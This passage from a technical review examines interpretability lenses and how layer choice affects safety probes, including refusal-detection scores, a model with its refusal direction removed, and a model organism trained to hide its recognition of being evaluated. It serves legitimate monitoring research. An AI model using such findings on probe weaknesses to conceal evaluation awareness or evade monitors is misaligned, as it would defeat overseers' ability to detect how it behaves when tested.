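The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked words were among the ten most common tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those first-layer words were no longer top-ranked at the last layer. They concluded that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context builds up.

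With the logit lens, they found the opposite: tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure at early layers, which is plausible, but the tuned lens may have its own problem there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the model, $A_l$ was effectively the identity matrix, and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. They conclude that the tuned lens's predictive advantage at those layers comes from ignoring its input.

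Suppose a lens always outputs the same distribution $q$, while the model's output on input $x$ is $p_x$. The training loss, the average of $D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)$, is smallest when $q$ is the average of all the $p_x$. The lens's top-ranked word would then always be the most common one, so it would produce early guesses of common words whatever the model was doing.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for a bias towards common words. In the first, the tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average, but a lens that ignored its input would pass this check perfectly. In the second, more persuasive check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked word in Pythia-6.9B's early layers. This suggests that the early stream is somewhat biased towards "the", although the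 check covers only that word.

Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens suggested that the model first moves the permitted answers to the top of its ranking, usually in the first half of the layers, and then chooses among them. To test this, they patched the activation from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with the answers A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. In three of the four models, the answers changed at the depth the lens predicted. In Llama3-8B the lens predicted the change too late, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, ranked among its top words.

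### Steering with lens readings

DoLa, a decoding method meant to make models more factual, uses the logit lens to change the output. At each step it finds the earlier layer $P$, within a chosen range, whose distribution $q_P$ differs most from the final distribution $q_L$. It then scores each plausible token $x$ by

$$\log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)},$$

which favours words whose probability rises between the two layers. The original study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models from seven families and searched for the best layer range and threshold for each. The table gives accuracy without and with DoLa for seven of them, on a test of truthful answers (TruthfulQA) and a test of factual completions (FACTOR).

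| Model | TruthfulQA, without → with | FACTOR, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 gained clearly on both tests, but part of its original gain on some TruthfulQA metrics disappeared when Da Silva and colleagues converted the scores into proper probabilities.

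They traced the problem to the readings from earlier layers. In the models they plotted, correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until some model-specific layer, where both rose together, so readings from before that layer were of little use for telling them apart. DoLa divides by $q_P$, so if $q_P$ gives all the candidate tokens the same probability, DoLa returns the final layer's ranking. A method can therefore appear to combine evidence from several layers while using only the last one.

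### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained map with a matrix of derivatives. For a vector at layer $l$ and position $t$, they ask how a small change would alter the final vector at the same position and at every later position $t'$ in the prompt. The answer is a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

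$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_l$ and then normalise and unembed as usual:

$$\text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

The softmax step converts logits to probabilities. For example, let $h_l = (1, 0)$ in the two-word vocabulary. The logit lens reads this as "Sorry", with a probability of 73%. Now suppose that, on average, later layers respond to each unit in the first entry by adding two units to the second, so that

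$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_l h_l = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian lens reads the same activation as "Sure", with a probability of 73%, because that is the word it tends to promote.

At the last layer, this lens also reduces to the model's output. A change in $h_{L,t}$ changes the last layer's output at position $t$ by the same amount and has no effect on other positions, since no layers remain to carry it there. The average Jacobian is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and the normalisation cancels the scaling factor. By default, Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the penultimate layer's output instead, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readings. This version is identical to the logit lens at the penultimate layer. They found fairly consistent results with and without the last block, with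 a small advantage for leaving it out.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains how the Jacobian lens differs from a map fitted by regression. If a model is processing the word "basketball" halfway through its layers, regression finds whatever tends to be present at the end, including ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the vector already contains.

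The derivative is also causal in a limited sense, because it describes a direction's average effect over many contexts, while a claim about behaviour concerns particular prompts. To test individual readings, Gurnee and colleagues treated each row of $W_U J_l$ as a direction for one word and intervened along it. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in a late reading. After they swapped the "Soccer" component of the activations for an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

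They also built a vector for each of many concepts from ordinary activations and split it into a part the lens can read, made up of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The readable part had only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping concepts along it brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of equal strength along the remainder. This is good evidence that the model uses the readable part when it names a concept. However, the test favours the readable part, because the model has to say the swapped word and the lens's directions are by construction the ones that promote such words.

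Questions with a hidden intermediate step are a harder test. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model has to arrive at France, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues could change the final answer by swapping the intermediate concept. They also ablated lens directions, including some related to evaluation awareness, to study what the model's behaviour depends on.

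### Three ranges of depth

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers into three ranges based on their Jacobian lens readings. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them as percentages of the model's depth. Up to about 38%, the readings are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92%, which they call the workspace, the readings contain abstract content that persists across tokens. In the last few layers, the readings shift to the next token.

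One experiment shows the switch. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the lens partway through "crookedly". In the middle layers, the top words included "thinking" and "fruit", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the top reading was "edly", the rest of the word being copied. When they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before switching to the next token.

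The boundaries come from several measurements:

- The similarities among the word directions form three blocks when compared across layers, covering roughly the first third, a long middle stretch and a short late one.
- The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero early on, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
- The tendency of the same word to stay at the top over neighbouring tokens is high in the middle and falls towards chance at the end.

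The jump in next-token accuracy is partly guaranteed, because the lens has to converge on the model's output. The measurements also show the depth at which the change happens and the accompanying loss of persistent content.

All three measurements depend on the lens, as the researchers acknowledge, so the early range could look noisy because the lens fails there rather than because content is absent. To check where the workspace starts without using a lens, they replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. They then tracked where the activation lay on the line between the activations for each country alone. In early layers, it moved smoothly as they changed the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near one end or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This supports the lower boundary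 of the workspace but provides little evidence about the upper one.

If the upper boundary is roughly right, leaving out only the last layer will not remove all the readings that track the next token. In a model with 80 layers, the last 8% of depth is six or seven layers. As with growing norms, an analyst who adds up lens readings across all layers would have to omit all of these late layers together. The 80% depth cutoff that Arditi and colleagues chose for refusal directions would exclude the whole late range and some of the workspace. Other models may have different boundaries, and according to the paper, the transitions are more gradual in some of them.

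### How the lenses compare

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations and substantial for the other four sets, which included poetry and the order of arithmetic operations.

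The typical failures appear on a prompt that required the model to get from the planet Mars to its colour, red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens already gave "red" at 38% and missed the step that the researchers were looking for, because it is trained to match the model's final output, which rewards producing the final answer as early as possible.

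The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. On multi-step questions, ablating its direction for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the direction from the logit or tuned lens. In models of three sizes, swapping along its directions flipped the answer more often.

Nanda points out a problem with counting a concept as found if it appears at any layer. Intermediate concepts probably remain in the residual stream until late in the model, where the logit lens is a good approximation. The logit lens can therefore get full credit for a concept it missed in all the earlier layers, so the scores may understate the Jacobian lens's advantage there. Leaving out single layers would probably not reveal this, because a concept that is readable at one late layer will usually be readable at neighbouring layers too. Scoring only the layers below, say,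 60% of depth would be more informative. However, Nanda also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly on these tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens.

In the final few layers, the readings of all three lenses converge and the cosines between their directions for the same word approach 1, so a comparison limited to those layers would show near-perfect agreement. But in the first third of the model, almost none of their top words match.

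### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Working from an advance draft of the paper, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They used 25 prompts and took derivatives up to the second-to-last layer. According to Nanda's review, they also found blocks of similar layers, but these were less cleanly separated, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Swapping concepts in the model's verbal reports had a weak effect in the expected direction. They replicated the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model.

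The results for multi-step questions were more troubling. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept had worked better in the workspace layers. Nanda suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy and that their concepts were linearly related. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city", then swapping the France direction for another country's changes the answer directly, so the experiment does not show that the model took an intermediate step.

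The team also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readings for ambiguous sentences such as puns and lines of verse. Steering against the directions for these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But ablating the directions had little effect, so it is unclear whether the model relies on them or they only accompany its processing of ambiguous text.

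The Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. For 60 prompts, the experimenter recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 0 of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the single win was a median rank of 221 against 220. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Excluding the first tokens of each sequence improved its ranks in early layers by up to 20 times, but it still lost at every layer.

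The test measured agreement with the next token, so the result is less of a contradiction than it appears. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three by that measure in Claude, and they consider this a strength because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts. A test on tokens up to five places ahead is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on later positions. It also did worse there, by 8 to 9 nats (units of log-probability) in the small model. But the experiment did not test for hidden intermediate concepts, which are not the same as upcoming tokens in ordinary text. GPT-2 also favours the logit lens, and both versions are tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 355 million parameters.

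The GPT-2 experiment also exposed a weakness in scoring lenses by rank. Both lenses share a constant from the final normalisation that favours common tokens. When the experimenter removed its effect, the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small worsened from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent success there came from favouring common tokens. In another variant, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrices. The Jacobian lens then scored better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top-ranked tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

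## Safety scores pooled across layers or read at the best layer

A lens or probe gives a separate reading at every layer, but a safety assessment usually needs a single number. Researchers get one by combining the readings or by picking the layer that works best. The result may depend heavily on one layer or on how the researchers chose it.

### Counting safety words in every layer

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose a protocol called JADR, which measures whether a model recognises a dangerous request before it starts to answer. They apply the Jacobian lens at the last position of the prompt and keep the 100 top-ranked tokens at each layer. They then count how many of these are on a fixed multilingual list of 170 safety words, such as "unsafe", "illegal" and "cannot". If $c(p, l)$ is the count for prompt $p$ at layer $l$, the prompt's score is the sum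 over layers,

$$T(p) = \sum_l c(p, l),$$

and the model's score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt $p_D$ outscores a random safe one $p_N$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big[T(p_D) > T(p_N)\big].$$

For example, if two dangerous prompts score 20 and 12 and two safe prompts score 15 and 5, the dangerous prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

The 313 dangerous prompts come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The 320 controls are harmless requests with alarming wording, 250 from the XSTest benchmark and 70 from OKTest, so a model can't score well just by reacting to violent vocabulary. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, three sizes of Qwen3, and two altered versions of Qwen3-4B, one with extra safety training (SafeRL) and one with its refusal direction removed. The last column of the table gives the share of answers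 to dangerous prompts that StrongREJECT's automatic grader rated as harmful.

| Model | AUC, summed over layers | AUC, best single layer | Best layer (number of layers read) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.983 | 25 (41) | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.983 | 26 (35) | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.973 | 26 (35) | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.984 | 21 (35) | 34.5% |
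| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.917 | 17 (27) | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.770 | 4 (35) | 90.4% |

In the first five models, the layer-by-layer AUC starts near 0.5, rises sharply, and stays at about 0.9 to 0.98 through the middle and late layers. In the model without its refusal direction, the AUC rises briefly and then returns to near chance.

The sum probably leaves out the final layer, although the paper does not say so. Each layer count it lists is one fewer than the model's number of transformer blocks, which is 42 for Gemma 2 9B, 28 for Qwen3-1.7B and 36 for the larger Qwen3 models. Leaving out the final layer would make sense because at that layer the Jacobian lens just reproduces the model's output. Prosvirnin and colleagues did not run a leave-one-layer-out check on the remaining layers.

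Their published data do limit how much any one layer can contribute. In a second version of the score, they weight each safety word by its rank $r$ in the list, using $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so that the first word counts 1 and the hundredth 0.15. For Gemma, the weighted sum averages 121.0 on dangerous prompts and 23.6 on safe ones, a gap of 97.4. They also plot the gap at each layer, which forms a dome that peaks at 6 to 9 units in the five models that keep their refusal direction. A single layer can therefore supply at most about 9% of the total gap in Gemma and Qwen3-8B, and about 23% in Qwen3-1.7B, where the total is only 39.2, so no single layer dominates in these three models. The score also counts words instead of adding up projections, so the growth of the residual stream cannot inflate the contribution of late layers.

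However, these limits apply to the average gap, and the AUC depends on how individual prompts are ordered. A direct test would subtract one layer's count from every prompt's score,

$$T_{(-l)}(p) = T(p) - c(p, l),$$

and recompute the AUC for each $l$. This would need no new model runs, because the researchers stored the top 200 tokens for every layer and prompt. They could also drop the last three or four layers together, which is roughly the range where readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the next token. To find out how much the final layer would contribute, they would have to compute the score with that layer added.

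The word list may matter more than the choice of layers. It mixes words about danger with words of refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize", and the lens reads the position just before the answer begins. A high count may therefore mean that the model has detected a danger, or that it is about to say "I cannot". The model without its refusal direction might still detect dangerous requests and have lost only the refusal words. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that this model's safety is broken at the level of representation, but a score recomputed without refusal words would be a better basis for that conclusion.

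SafeRL's score of 0.976 doesn't settle the question. SafeRL never opened with a plain refusal, so the score could reflect recognition, or it could come from the template its answers follow, which starts by saying that the request is illegal ("illegal" is on the list too). The template also makes SafeRL's 34.5% rate of harmful answers harder to interpret, because the grader may misclassify a long answer with safe alternatives as harmful.

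### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Instead of summing, a researcher can report the layer with the highest score. Suppose that layer $l$ has a true AUC of $A_l$ and that the measured value is $\hat A_l = A_l + e_l$, where $e_l$ is sampling error with an average of zero. Picking the highest measured value favours layers with lucky errors, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_l \hat A_l\big] \ge \max_l A_l.$$

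With 100 prompts in each class, the AUC of an uninformative layer has a standard error of about 0.041. If a model had 32 such layers with independent errors, the highest AUC among them would average about 0.585, even though the true value for each is 0.5. In practice, neighbouring layers share most of their content, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. It grows again if the researcher also chooses among several probes, word lists or token positions.

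A leave-one-layer-out check will not detect this. When the analyst drops the best layer and selects again, as the check requires, the second-best layer replaces it. In the example, that layer would average about 0.57, so the estimate would hardly change and the result would appear robust.

The model without its refusal direction scored 0.593 when layers were pooled and 0.770 at the best layer. The second score is too high to be explained by picking the best layer alone, since with 313 and 320 prompts the standard error is only 0.023, and the best of 35 uninformative layers would average about 0.55. Something at layer 4 does distinguish the two sets of prompts, but it may not be danger, since the sets come from different benchmarks and probably differ in style. The location is also unstable. Only layers 2 and 4 had an AUC more than 0.2 away from chance, and after the researchers compressed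 the model's weights to 4 bits, layers 10 and 12 did instead.

### Choosing layers on separate data

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and report the score on another. Nested cross-validation does this without giving up a large test set. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. The analyst then uses cross-validation within the other four to score every layer and select the best, and tests the resulting classifier on the part set aside. This process is repeated with each part as the test set, so the data used for a test never influence the choice of layer for that test.

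Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, pooled scores across layers to detect hallucinations. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer. LayerMix, their method, selects five layers by cross-validation and averages the predictions of their probes. Training a separate probe for each layer is sensible because a concept's direction can change a great deal with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports an average cosine of 0.285 between difference-in-means directions at the start and end of the range of layers where a concept forms. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at one layer had a cosine of about 0.97, so noise explains little of this rotation.

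The results, averaged over the three models and three datasets, were:

| Layers used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation (LayerMix) | 0.954 |

The last layer did no better than a random one, and the best layers were all around the middle of the model or slightly later. A stricter nested run changed the estimates by at most 0.010. LayerMix beats the best single layer by only 0.002, so it is safer to conclude that it matches that layer without having to select it in hindsight. Its lead over the last layer is 0.036, well above 0.010.

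Changing the number of selected layers from 3 to 10 also shifted the AUC by no more than 0.002. This suggests the same redundancy that Yu and colleagues found when they dropped single layers from their pooled classifier, although it is not a leave-one-layer-out check. Averaging over every layer was less reliable. Its AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.916, compared with 0.942 for LayerMix, though on FaithDial it was 0.001 higher than LayerMix.

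Nested cross-validation removes the bias from selecting the best layer, but it can't make a score generalise beyond the kind of data the analyst used. Lee and colleagues showed this in a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe at the best layer reached 0.943 on the prepared answers. The difference-in-means direction from those answers had an AUC of 0.477, about chance, on answers the model had written itself.

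### Fixing the layers in advance

A researcher can also take the range of layers from earlier work instead of using the new labels to choose it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which tests whether activations reveal that a model knows it is being tested, even when it never says so. To obtain labels, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations at 11 earlier positions, using lenses and probes built on the original model.

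They fitted the Jacobian lens at 63 of the model's 64 layers and averaged its readings over layers 24 to 58, which correspond to the range of depth that Gurnee and colleagues called the workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose this range without using the new labels, and it excludes the last few layers as a block. However, the replication by Nanda's team suggested that the boundaries may not fit a Qwen model.

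Donnelly and colleagues fixed the layers, but they still had other choices to make, including which of 22 ways of scoring evaluation-related words to use. Their headline result uses the best scoring rule at the best position. It had a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, but they chose it using those same benchmarks. A scoring rule taken directly from earlier work reached 0.531 at the same position. The best rule's AUC ranged from 0.821 on real user conversations to 0.516 on a benchmark of prompts edited to hint at a test.

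They selected each probe's layer on eight other benchmarks, using reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested, then froze the choice. They also put 12 neutral directions, unrelated to evaluation, through the same selection procedure, a control that would be useful in any layer search. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, below the neutral directions' 95th percentile of 0.692, so a search of this kind can produce 0.661 from neutral directions.

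Choosing the layer on separate data may still favour output words. For activations at the end of the reasoning, the search selected the last layer for three of the ten probes. The labels marked places where the original model was about to write about being tested, and the next word is easiest to read from the last layer. If that is why the search selected it, these probes would help little with a model trained not to write such sentences. Their median AUCs at the end of the reasoning were 0.417, 0.462 and 0.575.

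A surface cue can have a similar effect. In one of the four benchmarks, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. An activation at that position can score almost perfectly without containing anything about evaluation.

### A readable layer may not be an influential one

All these scores show where information about danger, hallucination or testing can be read, which is useful for building a monitor, but not that the layer causes the behaviour, as Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge about their own scores. Two of the studies also intervened, and in both a better reading did not predict a larger effect of the intervention.

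In Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues' logistic regression detected hallucinations on TruthfulQA with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.815 for the difference in means. When they added each method's direction to layer 18 at a range of strengths, the model's accuracy on truthful answers stayed between 32.5% and 33.0% with the regression direction, varying no more than it did with random directions. The difference in means, though worse at detection, changed accuracy by 5.8 percentage points across the range. This was a single experiment on one model and one dataset.

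Donnelly and colleagues found a starker contrast between predicting a behaviour and controlling it. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which, for example, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an evaluator. Just before the reasoning began, the direction predicted the section sign no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. Yet adding it at six layers raised the share of harmful requests that drew the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way at a different set of six layers cut the share to 0.2%.

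### Narrowing an ablation near the output

An intervention also requires choosing layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* ablates a concept's direction in three consecutive layers by default, starting just after the layers in which the concept forms. If the starting layer is beyond 85% of the model's depth, a "near-final rule" limits the ablation to that one layer, to keep the intervention out of the zone where the model prepares its output.

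The rule narrows the ablation but does not exclude the final layer. If a concept takes the whole depth of the model to form, the starting layer is the last one, so the rule ablates the layer that a cautious analyst might want to leave out.

The paper tested the rule on 391 combinations of 23 models and 17 concepts. It measured how much each ablation reduced the final-layer separation between sentences with and without the concept. The rule applied in 79 cases. It did better than the three-layer ablation in 60 of them, by 7.4 percentage points on average, but in the worst case it did 27.9 points worse. The average net gain was about 4.6 points over the 79 cases and 0.9 points over all 391. On the 12-layer GPT-2, the rule did better in only one of 11 cases.

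The paper therefore recommends using the rule only in models with at least 20 layers, where it improved 53 of 62 cases. That cutoff was chosen after looking at the failures in the same data, so the higher success rate has the same weakness as a best layer chosen on the test set. Many concepts also form in several stages at different depths, but the test checked the 85% limit only against the shallowest stage, which was the most prominent one in about a third of such cases. The benefit might change if the limit were applied to the depth of each ablation separately. The test measured only separation at the final layer, so it is unknown whether the rule changes what a model writes.

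## Removing one layer or one direction at a time

A layer can give a good reading even when the behaviour does not depend on it, so researchers also remove parts of a model and measure what changes. The result usually varies with the layer, partly because layers play different roles in the computation and partly because of the experiment itself. For instance, removing an earlier layer leaves more later layers that can compensate for the loss.

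### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a second experiment, they swapped two adjacent layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions on ordinary text. Most of the damage came from changing layers near the start and end of the model.

Swapping and deleting the first layer were both catastrophic, and made the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding, so without it every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers ruined some models' predictions, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. A swapped layer still adds its output, although it works from the wrong input, so losing a middle layer's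 contribution seems to matter more than computing it out of order.

They also offer an account of what the last layers do. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, but neurons that lower scores outnumber them in the final few layers. Running a block of five late layers twice made the predictions more confident. If this account is right, deleting the last layer mainly removes a final adjustment to token probabilities, so the damage is weak evidence about concepts the model formed earlier.

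Agreement on top predictions is also too coarse to settle a claim about a particular behaviour. Whether a model refuses can depend on the first few words of its answer, so it could keep 95% of its top predictions on ordinary text and still stop refusing.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, ran what they call a leave-one-out ablation on the 12 decoder layers of T5-base, an older model that they used to summarise news articles. They scored 50 summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The intact model scored 24.94. Removing layer 12, the last, lowered the score by 0.96 points, the largest drop from any single removal. Removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.64, layer 3 by 0.45 and layer 1 by 0.14. But removing layers 1 to 3 together lowered it by 4.47 points, 3.6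 times the sum of their separate drops.

An analyst who removed only one layer at a time would therefore have named the last layer as the most important and missed a much larger dependence on the early ones. The early layers may compensate for each other, as in the OR gate, or the model may tolerate a small disturbance but fail under a larger one. Onyshchuk and colleagues report joint removals only for layers at the start of the decoder, so the last three layers might matter just as much when removed together.

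The single-removal figures are weak evidence in any case. Removing layer 11 raised the score by 0.88 points, almost as much as removing layer 12 lowered it, and removing layers 1 and 2 together lowered it by only 0.07, less than removing layer 2 alone. Onyshchuk and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the change per summary had a standard deviation of 5 points (an assumed figure), the standard error for 50 summaries would be $5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.71$. The drop from removing layer 12 would then be 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable for the largest of 12 estimates, while the much larger drop from joint removal would be more than 6 standard errors.

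### What replaces the deleted output

An ablation replaces the value it removes with another, usually zero, the component's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or the value from another randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). Lad and colleagues used zero to match their layer-swapping experiment, where a mean computed for the normal order of layers would not have been appropriate.

The choice can change which layer appears most important. Suppose three layers write along the same direction, and a later component responds to the size of what each one writes but ignores its sign. Layer A always writes 5. Layer B writes +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest. Layer C writes 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. The table gives the average change in size that the later component receives (all numbers are invented).

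| Layer ablated | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation puts layer A first, mean ablation layer B, and resample ablation layer C.

Layer A carries no information about the prompt. Zero ablation has an effect only because it removes a constant 5 that the rest of the model has learned to rely on. A large effect under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that a layer carries information about, say, the danger of a request, unless the effect also appears under mean ablation or resampling. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the average may be a value that the layer never produces. Layer B's average is 0, which the later component has never received, so some of the damage could come from unfamiliar input. Resampling always supplies a value the layer does produce, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of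 the current prompt. The result also depends on which other prompts the researcher draws from. If they all resemble the original, replacing even an important layer's output will have almost no effect.

For the features of a sparse autoencoder, zero is a natural replacement because each feature is inactive on most tokens. It is harder to defend for whole layers, which almost never write nothing. Directional ablation also sets a value to zero, namely the component along the chosen direction. If every prompt has a large positive component there, the ablation removes that shared offset along with whatever distinguishes one prompt from another. Resetting the component to its average $m$, with

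$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r + m\,\hat r,$$

would preserve the offset. A layer whose effect disappears under this version probably contributed only the offset.

### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair makes an ablation look less damaging than the removed component's own contribution would suggest. Let $w$ be a token's row of the unembedding matrix, and let $f'_k$ be what a later layer $k$ adds once layer $l$ is gone. Ignoring the final normalisation, deleting layer $l$ changes the token's logit by

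$$\Delta z = -\,w \cdot f_l + \sum_{k > l} w \cdot (f'_k - f_k).$$

The first term is the direct loss and the sum is the response of the later layers. If layer 10 contributes 3 units to the logit and later layers respond to its removal by adding 1.4 more than usual, the logit falls by only 1.6.

At the last layer the sum is empty, so the measured drop equals the direct loss. A last layer that contributes 2 units would then appear more important than layer 10, which contributes 3. A layer sweep can therefore favour late layers even when all the measurements are correct. To separate the two terms, a researcher can hold the later layers at their outputs from the normal run, so that only the direct loss remains, and compare the result with an ordinary ablation.

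McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token. Such a layer can reduce an ablation's effect without any dedicated backup, by lowering the score less when it is already lower. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a model to cope with missing parts.

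Deleting a middle layer may have little effect because of self-repair, or because several layers do overlapping work in a normal run. Lad and colleagues mention both explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them, since both predict a small effect when one layer is missing.

### Models that rebuild deleted content

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, are an extreme case of the problem. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two of them, including Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Ouro's training makes the residual stream readable as words at the end of every pass, and the next pass converts those words back into its own internal form.

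The researchers gave the model a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. The word "Italy", which is not in the riddle, became readable in the second pass and stayed readable in the third and fourth. But when they used the lens's linear map to carry the second pass's internal state forward, the concept did not arrive in the third, even though the state kept much of its overall size. They conclude that each pass recomputes the content. Ablating such content therefore requires intervening on every remaining pass, because any untouched pass can restore it.

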